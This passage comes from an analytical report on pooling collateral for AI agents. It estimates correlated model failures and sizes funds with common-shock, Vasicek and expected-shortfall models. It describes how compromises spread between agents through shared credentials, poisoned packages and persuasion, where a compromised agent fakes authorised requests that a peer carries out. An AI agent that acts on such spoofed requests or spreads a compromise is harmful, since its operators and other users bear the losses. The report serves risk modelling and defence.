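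| Study and task | Same provider or same model | Different providers or models | Ceiling on the effective number of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 (same provider) | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 (same provider) | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, sentence judgements | not separated | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasts | not tested | 0.77 | 1.3 |
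| *Shared Item-Level Error*, rough estimates | about 0.9 (same model) | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Changing the provider makes little difference in Chen's results, but changing the model matters a good deal in the estimation study. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found the same pattern in a preregistered experiment with 18,000 missions, in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, their failures had a correlation of 0.92, and both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association. Choosing that model from another provider did not significantly reduce it further.

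There are good reasons to doubt that these correlations apply directly to yearly losses. If they did, a pool of 1,000 agents would spread risk only as well as two or three independent agents, and pooling would be almost useless.

### Are some questions simply hard for every model?

Models can fail together without sharing any defect, simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and that two models each fail on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. Each model fails on 30% of all questions, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would fail on 9%. Instead, both fail on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, and the correlation between their failures is 0.19.

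Researchers correct for this with item-response models, which come from educational testing. These estimate each AI model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. The estimates give the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. Subtracting that probability from the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, leaves a residual. If two models' residuals are correlated, the models have something in common that these estimates don't explain.

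Adjusting for item difficulty can remove nearly all of the measured correlation between models' failures. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compiled past results for 395 models on 27,842 items. The median CAPA score was 0.498, while the median residual correlation after adjustment was −0.018. Because these are different measures, difficulty may not account for the whole drop, but the result is consistent with difficulty causing most of the joint failure. The groups of models that failed together bore almost no relation to the companies that made them.

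Ten model services that answered 1,500 new questions showed a residual dependence of 0.068 across families. That is small for someone choosing a model, but if it behaves like a correlation, it limits a pool of any size to the equivalent of about 15 independent agents. When Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions, joint failure rose to 4.3 times its usual level, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.9. Milder tests, in which models received the same wrong evidence or instruction, gave mostly inconclusive results. Models that fail almost independently on ordinary work may therefore still fail together under a particular kind of attack.

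The study, from a small research site called Future Shock, has considerable limits. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had enough questions in common to compare. The first public release contains reports but not the underlying answers, so outsiders can't recalculate all the results. Zinner cautions that the conflict test shows one way models can fail together but doesn't measure how common such conflicts are in practice.

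Academic work supports the main finding but casts doubt on how to interpret it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzes the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. When the analysis allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly and some turned slightly negative. When it included only OpenAI's models, they appeared nearly unrelated, although they probably share architecture and training data. Adding other companies' models made their correlation reappear. The method infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard until some other model gets it right. An adjusted correlation near zero can therefore mean either that the models are independent or that the whole comparison group has the same weakness.

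Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty from how much people disagreed about each item. This measure is imperfect too, because every model can misjudge a sentence that people find obvious. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty left an average correlation of 0.06, far below the observed 0.39. Difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer groupings. Goel and colleagues likewise found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

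A pool's operators need to know whether hard tasks reach many members at the same time, and they don't have to decide which of these groups is right. If agents meet their hard tasks on different days, shared difficulty does little harm. But a market crash is a hard task that every trading agent faces in the same hour, and adjusting for difficulty would remove from the measurement the joint losses that the pool must pay.

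### From wrong answers to simultaneous losses

Benchmark correlations are calculated across questions, but a pool's risk depends on how agents' losses correlate across years. Either correlation can be zero when the other is not. In the example with easy and hard questions, suppose each agent handles thousands of tasks a year that are unrelated to other agents' tasks. When one agent gets a hard task, the others are then no more likely to get one, so their yearly losses are independent even though their test errors had a correlation of 0.19. Conversely, agents whose test errors are unrelated may all fail in the same week if someone poisons a package they share.

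Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the usual measures of dependence, including correlation, are limited by how often each agent fails, and can rank two situations in the wrong order when those rates differ. A correlation of 0.4 among models that get 30% of questions wrong therefore can't simply be applied to agents that cause a loss in 1% of years.

Even a correct yearly correlation leaves the worst years undetermined. Let q be the yearly chance of a common shock, a the chance that an agent fails in a year with the shock, and b the chance that it fails in any other year. If p is its overall chance of failing, the correlation between two agents is

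q × (1 − q) × (a − b)² / (p × (1 − p))

Many combinations of q and a give the same number of effective agents. Each of the following pools has 1,000 agents, an overall failure rate of 1% and a pairwise correlation of 0.086, so each has about 12 effective agents.

| Yearly chance of the shock | Average failures in a year with the shock | Average failures in other years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97 | 0.3 |
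| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 931 | 9 |

A safety target of 99.5% would ignore the 1-in-1,000 shock, which is the one that would ruin almost every member.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together, and measures the resulting error. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17, or 5.2%. Chen compared this with a one-factor Gaussian copula, in which a model fails when the sum of a shared random influence and its own random influence falls below a threshold. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this type of copula for language-model errors. Chen's copula, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of problems. The real figure was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Using a separate correlation for every pair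 raised the prediction only to 2.3%, and a statistical model with stronger dependence in extreme cases raised it to 2.6%.

Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. Still, Kohli found a similar excess. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

More data doesn't necessarily improve a pool's estimate of how far agents fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the chosen model of dependence is wrong, a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

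### Hidden common causes and contagion

Suppose forty agents fail in one afternoon. They may all have installed the same faulty update, or one compromised agent may have sent malicious instructions to the other thirty-nine. A log that records only the number of failures per day will look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one happened. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

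Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint failures could be produced by some hidden condition shared by agents that otherwise fail independently. A record of which agents failed therefore can't rule out a hidden common cause, even when one agent's failure did cause another's.

Agents can also act alike without a shared shock or an infection. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, study a theoretical fleet in which each agent's behaviour depends partly on what the others do. If agents defer to one another more under stress, the fleet develops a common source of risk even though no outside event has struck all its members. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and describe fitting the theory to real data as the central open problem. However, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models asked separately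 for trading signals agreed without communicating. Similar trades are therefore weak evidence that agents have been copying each other.

Bhardwaj's 0.92 is similarly ambiguous because the second agent received the first one's work, so some of its failures could have come from bad input rather than a shared weakness. The figure dropped after the researchers changed the model but kept the handoff, which is better evidence that sharing a model mattered.

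A pool can test its own agents by first running them in isolation on identical inputs, so that any joint failures beyond those expected by chance must come from what the agents share. It then reconnects them and measures how much joint failure increases. For real incidents, it needs the times of the failures, the versions installed and the messages exchanged. Contagion tends to follow the connections between agents, whereas a faulty component affects agents that have it whether or not they are connected. Timing alone can mislead because, for example, a thief may use stolen keys weeks after taking them.

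A pool can reduce the damage from a faulty update by limiting how many members use the same model, but this may do little against an infection that passes easily between models. To stop such an infection, the pool has to cut or filter the connections it spreads through.

### Splitting a failure rate in two

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with backup pumps and valves. A plant may have several identical pumps so that one can replace another, but a design fault or a maintenance error can disable them all. The beta-factor method, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, divides each component's failure rate into two parts:

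total rate = rate from separate causes + rate from shared causes

The beta factor is the fraction of an agent's failure risk that comes from shared causes. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default method for shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If an agent has a 1% yearly chance of failing and a beta factor of 10%, shared causes account for 0.1 percentage points of that chance and separate causes for the other 0.9.

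In its original form, the method assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. That would turn the 0.1 percentage points into a 1-in-1,000-year event that strikes the entire pool. For agents this is usually too pessimistic about the number affected and too optimistic about the frequency. *Per-State Signatures* also covers a version in which the shock disables each component with some fixed probability, and others in which the size of the shock varies. With a fixed probability, the calculation becomes

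beta factor × yearly failure rate = yearly chance of the shock × fraction of agents affected

The beta factor determines only the product on the right, so a pool needs a separate estimate of the affected fraction. The pool's inventory can give an upper limit on that fraction.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to three language models that read the hazard statements on chemical safety pages and voted on the result. The researchers had no measurement of the shared part, so they tried values from zero to 100% of the best model's failure rate. This raised their upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model's estimated failure rate was itself low. The small effect here is no reason to expect the same in a pool of separate agents, which has no vote to correct individual errors.

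The researchers made 270 calls to the models but used only nine chemicals, and all seven of one model's failures occurred on the same chemical. Repeating a task shows whether an agent is consistent but adds little information about which other tasks it will fail. A pool estimating shared failures should therefore base its sample size on the number of distinct tasks, not runs.

### A starting range

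No published study measures the beta factor of working agents, so a new pool has to estimate it by judgement at first. Recent incidents give a rough idea of how often shared failures occur. Between April 2025 and October 2026, at least four events reached many users of the same AI product at once: the GPT-4o update, the government-ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the two attacks on LiteLLM. That is between two and three a year, and none is known to have caused a wave of financial claims. The yearly chance of such a wave would be about 10% if one in 25 of these events caused one, and about 1% if one in 250 did.

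The affected fraction depends on the pool. If 45% of members use one vendor's model and a bad update makes two-thirds of them cause a loss, the event affects 30% of the pool. If 30% of members use a package that is poisoned, and one in ten of them installs the poisoned version before it is removed, the event affects 3%. An attack that works on the three largest vendors' models could reach 80% of members and succeed against three-quarters of them, affecting 60% of the pool.

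The following range is a reasonable starting point for a pool of 1,000 agents with a yearly failure rate of 1%. Each row assumes a beta factor of 30%, so shared causes account for 0.3 percentage points of that rate.

| Event | Yearly chance | Fraction of the pool that causes a loss | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package or faulty tool | 10% | 3% | 182 |
| Bad update to the most common model | 1% | 30% | 12 |
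| Attack that works across vendors | 0.5% | 60% | 6 |

The rows are alternative assumptions for testing a fund. A pool operator who considers all three events possible must add their shared parts together, which gives a higher beta factor or a higher total failure rate.

The pool can correct the fractions fairly quickly by updating its inventory and testing its agents, but the probabilities will stay uncertain for much longer. If the yearly chance of a shock is 1%, there is a 95% chance of five years without one. If the yearly chance is 10%, there is still a 59% chance, so five quiet years at the start would not justify lowering the estimate from 10% to 1%.

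## Calculating how much more collateral a common failure requires

The running example has 1,000 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. Suppose a bad model update has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would make 30% of these agents cause a loss. The collateral needed then rises from $1,900 to about $30,000 per agent, even if each agent's overall chance of failing stays at 1%.

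### Ordinary years and shock years

The common-shock model sorts years into two kinds. As in the correlation formula, q is the yearly chance of a shock, and a and b are each agent's chances of failing in years with and without one. Within a year of either kind the agents fail independently, so all the dependence comes from their sharing the same kind of year. An agent's overall chance of failing, p, is the weighted average:

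p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here p is 1%, q is 1% and a is 30%. Shock years contribute 0.3 percentage points of p, and the other 99% of years contribute the remaining 0.7, so b is 0.7% / 0.99, or 0.707%. An ordinary year brings about 7 failures instead of 10, and a shock year brings about 300.

The fund must be large enough that claims exceed it in no more than 0.5% of years. The chance of more than K failures is

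(1 − q) × (chance of more than K in an ordinary year) + q × (chance of more than K in a shock year)

Once K passes about 50, the first term is practically zero. The second term is 1% times the chance that a shock year brings more than K failures, so that chance can be at most one half. The median shock year has 300 failures, so the fund needs $30 million, almost sixteen times what it needed when failures were independent.

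A fund of that size falls short in nearly half of all shock years, though seldom by much, because 95% of shock years have between about 272 and 328 failures. Raising the safety target from 99.5% to 99.9% adds only $1,900 per agent.

The pairwise correlation in this pool is only about 0.086, and a manager who relied on it could hold far too little collateral. The correlation gives the right standard deviation for the average loss, about $2,930 per agent. A bell curve with that spread would put the 99.5% point at about $8,500, less than a third of what the pool needs. This estimate is too low because the pool's losses have two peaks, one near 7 failures and a much smaller one near 300.

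Recruiting more members does not help.

| Agents in the pool | Collateral per agent if failures are independent | Collateral per agent with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,900 | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | about $1,080 | $30,000 |

Adding the first few members still greatly reduces the collateral each agent needs, since an agent on its own would need $100,000. Once the pool has ten members, adding more brings no further reduction. The pool is still worth having because each operator posts 70% less than it would for a separate bond, but all of that saving arises because a shock spares 70% of the agents.

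Growth makes a slightly underfunded pool more likely to run out. Xu and colleagues prove that if a pool's assets per member stay below the average loss in a shock year, its chance of ruin rises to at least q, the chance of a shock year, as it grows. With $29,000 per agent, a pool of 1,000 runs out in 0.74% of years, because some shock years happen to bring fewer than 290 failures. In a pool of 100,000, the share of agents that fail varies much less, so the pool runs out in every shock year, or 1% of years. With $31,000 per agent, the effect reverses and the large pool almost never runs out.

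### Changing the size and frequency of the shock

The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 agents and other shocks. Each agent's overall chance of failing stays at 1%, and the target stays at 99.5%.

| Yearly chance of the shock | 3% of agents fail | 10% fail | 30% fail | 60% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,800 |
| 0.4% | $2,100 | $2,000 | $1,900 | $1,700 |
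| 0.6% | $2,500 | $9,100 | $28,600 | $58,500 |
| 1% | $3,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

In the lower two rows, the requirement is close to the affected fraction times $100,000 and depends little on the shock's exact frequency. This helps because a pool can estimate the fraction from its inventory and tests. Even a frequent shock requires little collateral if it affects few members. For example, the poisoned package in the starting range has a 10% yearly chance and affects 3% of the pool, and it requires $3,900 per agent.

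Worryingly, in the upper two rows, with a 0.4% chance of a shock, the requirement falls as the shock gets worse. Each agent's overall chance of failure is fixed at 1%, so a more destructive shock accounts for more of that 1% and leaves fewer failures for ordinary years. At this target, the fund is sized almost entirely for ordinary years, so the requirement falls with them.

So a great deal depends on whether the yearly chance of the shock is above or below 0.5%, and no pool will be able to tell. A century without a shock has a 67% probability if the yearly chance is 0.4%, and a 55% probability if it is 0.6%. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a guide to modelling the costs of AI software, concludes that there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly extreme losses go together. The only substitutes it finds are cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and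 faulty model releases. Storm insurers have an easier job because, as Leung and colleagues point out, a hurricane has an outside trigger and a measurable intensity that tracks the damage, whereas a fault in an upstream model has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

### The non-diversifiability theorem

Expected shortfall (ES) behaves more sensibly. Nagaraj and Lee derive a formula for it in their August 2026 monograph. They write each agent's loss as the sum of a shared part, which is zero unless a shock occurs, and an individual part that is independent of the shock and of other agents. Let M be the average amount that a shock adds to each agent's loss, q its yearly chance, m the mean individual loss and t the confidence level. As the number of agents grows, the ES of the average loss per agent tends to

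M × q / (1 − t) + m

provided that q is no greater than 1 − t. The number of agents doesn't appear, so no amount of growth brings the ES below this level. If there is no shared part, the ES falls all the way to m, the expected loss.

In a large pool, the individual parts of the losses average out to m, so the average loss is m in an ordinary year and M + m in a shock year. ES is the average over the worst fraction 1 − t of years. When q is smaller than 1 − t, that fraction includes all the shock years, which make up a share q / (1 − t) of it, so ES equals m + Mq / (1 − t).

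In the running example, m is $707 and M, the difference between the average losses in shock years and other years, is $29,293. Individual losses are more variable in shock years, which departs from the theorem's assumptions, but in a large pool only the averages matter. At a confidence level of 95%, shock years make up a fifth of the worst 5% of years, and the formula gives an ES of about $6,600. At 99%, the condition holds with equality, so the worst 1% of years are exactly the shock years and the ES is $29,293 + $707, or $30,000.

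The condition fails at 99.5%, because shocks occur in 1% of years and the worst 0.5% cannot include them all. The formula would give $59,293, almost twice the average loss in a shock year. The correct figure for a very large pool is still $30,000, because the worst 0.5% of years are all shock years. For 1,000 agents it is about $31,200, because those years are the half of shock years with the larger losses.

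Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulation. They set the size of the shock to 1, its probability to 3%, the mean individual loss to 0.15 and the confidence level to 95%. With these inputs, the formula gives 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18, and a simulated fleet of 2,048 agents gave 0.752. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show how large or frequent real shocks are. They describe the monograph as preliminary and its views as their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

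The theorem assumes that every agent in a large fleet has the same exposure on average and that the shock either happens or doesn't. The main conclusion holds without either assumption, for any shock that reaches a fixed share of the members.

### How the banking formula differs

Banks had to solve a similar problem for loans, because a recession makes many borrowers default at once. The standard solution, from Vasicek's *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002), is the one-factor Gaussian copula that Chen tested on language models' errors. In this model, a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below its debt. That value depends on the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and on the borrower's own luck, and both follow a normal distribution. A correlation parameter, ρ, sets the weight of the shared factor relative to the borrower's own luck.

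If the shared factor takes a particular value, the borrowers default independently, so in a large portfolio the share that defaults is simply the chance of default given that value. Putting in a value of the factor so bad that only 1 − t of years are worse gives

share failing = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(t)) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For agents with p at 1%, a ρ of 0.2 and a target of 99.5%, the expression in the outer brackets is (−2.326 + 0.447 × 2.576) / 0.894, or −1.313. The share failing is 9.5%, so the pool would need about $9,500 per agent.

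That is less than a third of the figure from the common-shock model, but part of the gap comes from the choice of ρ. ρ is the correlation between the hidden asset values, and the correlation between fail-or-not outcomes is much lower. A ρ of 0.2 gives a pairwise correlation between outcomes of about 0.024. Matching the 0.086 of the common-shock example requires a ρ of about 0.42, and the two models still give different figures at that value.

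| Safety target | Share failing, common shock | Vasicek formula, ρ = 0.2 | Vasicek formula, ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| 99.5% | 30% | 9.5% | 19.5% |
| 99.9% | 32% | 15% | 34% |
| 99.99% | 33% | 23% | 55% |

The first and last columns have the same failure rate and pairwise correlation. In Vasicek's model, the economy can worsen by degrees, so losses rise smoothly. The common-shock model allows only ordinary years and disasters, so its losses stay low up to the 99% point and then jump to about 30%. They barely rise after that because the model limits how many agents the shock can reach.

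A faulty update looks more like the common-shock model, since a vendor either ships it or doesn't. The model's plateau is less believable, because nobody knows that a bad update would affect 30% of the pool and not 50%. If that fraction varies from one shock to another, the flat part of the curve starts to slope upward like Vasicek's. A cautious pool could calculate its collateral with both models and hold the larger amount. With matching correlations, the common-shock model gives the larger amount at 99.5% and Vasicek's does at 99.9%.

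Nagaraj and Lee used the same normal-factor construction to simulate a fleet in which a shared factor made attacks on the agents coincide. At 99%, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against recoverable financial losses. The reserve per agent fell to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents and to $782 in a fleet of 256 that shared a model. Sharing a model therefore made the pooled reserve about five times as large, but it was still much smaller than the total needed to cover each agent separately. The dollar amounts are again illustrative, but this pattern matches the running example.

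Bank rules use a version of Vasicek's formula to set a capital charge for each loan without looking at the rest of the portfolio. Gordy (2002) shows that this works only if a single shared factor drives all the correlation and no loan makes up more than a tiny share of the total. A pool of agents will probably break both conditions. Its members share models, packages, clouds and laws, which fail for different reasons, and one trading agent may have a limit a hundred times that of its neighbours. If so, the pool has to calculate collateral for all its members together.

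### Shocks too rare for the safety target

The three pools discussed earlier have the same average failure rate (1%) and pairwise correlation (0.086) but differ in how often the shock comes. Their value at risk and expected shortfall at the 99.5% level are as follows.

| Yearly chance of the shock | Average failures in a shock year | VaR per agent | ES per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97 | $11,300 | $11,700 |
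| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30,000 | $31,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 931 | $1,800 | $20,200 |

VaR and ES are almost equal in the first two pools. In the third, VaR is slightly lower than it would be if the agents were independent, even though a shock makes almost all of them fail in one year out of a thousand. The shock is rarer than the 0.5% threshold, so it could cost a hundred times as much without changing the VaR.

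Expected shortfall (ES) is the average number of failures in the worst 0.5% of years, so it includes the shock in proportion to its frequency. A fifth of those years are shock years with about 931 failures and the rest are ordinary years with about 19, which makes the ES roughly 202.

Holding the ES does not make the third pool safe. A fund of $20.2 million could pay only 202 of the 931 claims from the shock, or 22%, compared with 2% for a fund based on VaR. Paying every victim in full would require $93,100 per agent, which is hardly less than a separate bond. ES is more useful as a warning. When it is eleven times the VaR, as it is here, the pool is exposed to a risk that its safety target leaves out.

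ES is also much less sensitive to small errors in the estimated frequency. For a shock that hits 60% of the pool, raising its yearly chance from 0.4% to 0.6% moves the VaR from $1,700 to $58,500, while the ES rises from about $48,000 to about $60,000. The attack across vendors in the starting range has a yearly chance of exactly 0.5%, which is where the VaR jumps. A pool that relies on that estimate should plan for an ES of about $60,000 per agent. Adding the risk of the bad update barely changes this figure, because the attack alone accounts for the worst 0.5% of years.

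The confidence level still needs thought. Xu and colleagues base their premium on the worst 5% of cases, and at that level the ES in the running example was only $6,600. That may be enough to set a price, but a fund of that size would run out early in any shock year.

### What locked money costs

Suppose an operator's locked money earns 5 percentage points a year less than it would elsewhere. Collateral of $30,000 per agent then costs $1,500 a year, which is more than the $1,000 the agent is expected to cost in claims. If failures were independent, the $1,900 of collateral would cost $95 a year. The shock therefore raises the total yearly cost of cover from $1,095 to $2,500 per agent, even though expected claims stay the same. A separate bond of $100,000 for each agent would bring the total to $6,000.

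The 5% rate is an assumption. At 2% the collateral would cost $600 a year, and at 10% it would cost $3,000. Above about 3.3%, it would cost more than the expected claims.

Most of this money sits idle nearly all the time. The extra $28,100 per agent that the shock makes necessary costs operators $1,405 a year and pays victims about $275 a year on average, or roughly one dollar for every five spent. Holding a dollar of collateral costs five cents a year, so if it is used once in a hundred years, operators spend five dollars for each dollar used. For a shock that comes once in a thousand years, they would spend fifty.

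Collecting yearly premiums instead of holding a reserve would avoid this cost, but the shock may come before the premiums have built up. Xu and colleagues give the example of a provider that insures 100,000 customers and has a 1% yearly chance of a systemic failure that costs each of them $50,000 on average. The expected cost is $50 million a year, but the failure itself would cost $5 billion, which is a hundred years of premiums set at the expected cost.

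Their simulations of invented portfolios tested premiums alone, with no outside capital. Premiums that left out the charge for ES covered the year's claims and expenses in only a few per cent of runs, even with a larger margin on the expected loss. Adding 30% of the ES to the premium raised that share to 23.8%, and adding all of it raised it to 79.8%, still well below the 99.5% used here.

Charging for tail losses also drives customers away. In a related test, Xu and colleagues measured the share of simulated tasks for which cover was worth more to the customer than its price. When the charge rose from 30% to 100% of the ES, that share fell from 78.7% to 51.5%. Allowing the insurer to review or stop risky actions beforehand brought it back to 67.5%. The percentages depend on made-up losses, but operators with low-value agents would face the same choice in a real pool. For example, an agent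 that earns its operator $2,000 a year is worth running at a cost of $1,095 but not at $2,500.

Trout and colleagues expect the same of the wider market. If the industry does little to control extreme losses, they write, premiums and capital requirements will be higher and harder to set, as they have been in cyber insurance for decades. The calculation here shows why, since a pool's operators can measure the cost of ordinary failures within a few years, but more than half of the pool's total cost comes from an event they have never seen.

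### Can money stand in for prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that, for some of the harm agents do, no reserve of any size can replace prevention. They say bank capital works because it has the same unit as the losses it absorbs, a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and a later payment can make good a loss of money. They think harm by agents meets none of these conditions. One session may leak passwords, misdirect a payment and violate a regulation, with no agreed rate for converting one harm into another. The safeguards aren't interchangeable either, since spare hours of human review can't make a payment reversible. And some acts can't be undone; for example, nobody can recall stolen data once it has been copied.

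They state the last point as a theorem about a single agent. Suppose a catastrophic act does at least $50,000 of damage and has a 0.59% chance of occurring, and the operator will accept an expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 1% of cases) of at most $2,500. The act alone contributes at least $50,000 × 0.59% / 1%, or about $29,500, which is about twelve times the limit. If review and rollback can't reduce the act's probability or damage, no amount of spending on them will bring the expected shortfall within the limit. To meet it, the operator has to remove the agent's ability to perform the act.

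For a fleet, the result resembles the non-diversifiability theorem. The ES of irreversible harm tends to a floor made up of a baseline plus

size of the harm × fraction of agents exposed × added chance that an exposed agent acts × (1 − strength of prevention) × q / (1 − t)

Adding agents doesn't lower this floor. Detecting the harm afterwards doesn't either, because detection isn't in the formula. The operator can still lower the floor by preventing the act or by reducing the fraction of agents that the shock can reach. In a simulation of 4,096 agents with the harm set to 1, the floor was 0.307, compared with 0.304 from the formula, and stronger detection didn't change it.

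Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. Detection fails in the theorem because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it always comes too late. They acknowledge that if human reviewers can block a share of the catastrophic acts, the floor for a single agent falls by that share and prevention becomes partly replaceable. In their fleet model, they also assume that the shock reaches all the exposed agents at once. Real failures often take minutes or hours to spread, so detecting the first few can protect other agents, as it did when PyPI blocked the poisoned versions of LiteLLM. Detection that fast would reduce the fraction exposed, which does matter in the theorem.

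The argument also has limited force against compensation, because money can completely repair the loss from some irreversible acts. One of the monograph's own examples is a payment that nobody can claw back. If the pool pays the victim the same amount, the victim has lost only time. Destroyed equipment is similar, as long as the payment covers the replacement and the interruption. Leaked medical records are harder to compensate for. A court may award damages, but the records stay public, and people can reasonably disagree about whether any sum is enough. A pool can promise a fixed payment for such a leak, but it should not describe the payment as full repair.

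The argument does establish that collateral, once an operator has posted it, neither stops the harm nor shrinks the next shock. Prevention does both, and we can use the common-shock model to estimate how much money it saves. Suppose the operators of half the 450 agents that the bad update can reach withdraw those agents' permission to make large payments, and this prevents their losses in a shock. The affected fraction of the pool then falls from 30% to 15%, and the collateral requirement falls to $15,000 per agent. Each member of the pool saves an average of $750 a year on locked capital and $150 a year in expected claims. The whole pool saves $900,000 a year, or $4,000 for each of the 225 agents that gave up the permission.

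## Allowing for failures that spread between agents

The common-shock model covers causes that reach every exposed agent directly, such as a bad model update. A compromise can also start in one agent and pass to the next through a password they share, a file they both read or a message one of them acts on. The number of claims then depends on how the agents are connected, which an inventory of shared parts doesn't show.

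### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, b, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. (It has nothing to do with the b in the common-shock model.)

b = number of agents contacted × chance of passing on the compromise at each contact

Suppose each compromised agent contacts four others and has a 20% chance of compromising each, so it compromises 0.8 agents on average (b = 0.8). Those compromise 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five agents including the first. If the chance per contact is 30%, b is 1.2, and each round of compromises tends to be larger than the one before until too few uncompromised agents remain to sustain the growth.

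Pooling also stops working at a branching ratio of 1. Below that threshold, an outbreak averages five agents whether the pool has 1,000 members or 100,000, so growth dilutes the loss. Above it, a large outbreak hits a fixed share of the members, as a common shock does, and growth no longer dilutes the loss. This assumes that the number of contacts per agent stays the same as the pool grows. If every member can message every other, a 0.1% chance of spread per contact gives a branching ratio of about 1 in a pool of 1,000 and about 2 in a pool of 2,000.

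A single outbreak can exhaust the $1.9 million fund even when the ratio is below 1. At a ratio of 0.8, about one outbreak in twenty reaches more than 20 agents, which is enough to do so.

### From outbreak size to claims

Let S be the share of the pool that a large outbreak eventually reaches. An agent escapes if none of the compromised agents passes the compromise to it. On average, bS of them would do so, and if links between agents are random, the chance that none does is exp(−bS). The share that escapes is 1 − S, so

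S = 1 − exp(−bS)

Nagaraj and Lee take this equation from the mathematics of random networks. One can solve it by guessing S, putting the guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. For b = 2, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.63, then 0.72, then 0.76, and the values settle at 0.80.

| Branching ratio | Share of the pool reached | Claims among 1,000 agents | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
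| 0.8 | very small | 5 on average | $0.5 million |
| 1.2 | 31% | 314 | $31.4 million |
| 2 | 80% | 797 | $79.7 million |

The costs are for the case where every compromised agent causes its full loss. If only a quarter of them do, the costs are a quarter as large.

Many compromises die out early even when b is above 1. In this model, S is also the chance that a compromise starting in a random agent grows into a large outbreak. If such a compromise starts somewhere in the pool in 5% of years, a large outbreak follows in 1.6% of years at b = 1.2 and in 4% at b = 2. Both rates exceed the safety target's limit of 0.5%, so the pool would need roughly $31,000 per agent at b = 1.2 and $80,000 at b = 2. It should hold somewhat more at b = 1.2, because the size of a large outbreak among 1,000 agents would typically vary by about 80 agents in either direction. An attacker can also make a large outbreak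 almost certain by starting from a well-connected agent.

Because the size of an outbreak changes steeply around b = 1, a small error in estimating b can leave the fund far too small. A pool that estimates b at 0.9 expects outbreaks of ten agents, but if the true value is 1.2, it may face 314 claims. Nobody is likely to measure b precisely enough to rule out such an error, so the pool should size its fund using the upper end of the estimate.

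### Persuasion as a second route

Nagaraj and Lee distinguish two ways a compromise can spread between agents. On the technical route, an attacker uses something two agents share, such as a credential or a tool. On the other, a compromised agent asks a second agent to do something and makes the request look authorised. The second agent then does the damage with its own legitimate permissions, without having been broken into.

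In the main model, the branching ratios for technical spread and persuasion are added together. A fleet with a technical ratio of 0.8 looks safe on that ratio alone. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. If persuasion adds 0.8, the total is 1.6, and a large outbreak reaches 64%.

Adding the ratios depends on the assumption that an agent can pass on the compromise by both routes, however it was compromised. But an agent that has only been persuaded may have no stolen credential or exploit to pass on. If it can spread only the persuasion, a large outbreak requires one of the two ratios to exceed 1 on its own. With ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, neither does, and a technical compromise would reach about eight agents on average. The same measurements can therefore imply about eight claims, or more than 300 if the ratios are added.

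Nagaraj and Lee think the additive version usually fits agents with a shared workspace, where the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read. The sum is the safer figure for setting collateral, since it can only overstate the true ratio. A pool could also check which version fits by testing whether agents that have accepted a false request go on to expose others by technical means.

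### Agents that follow their peers

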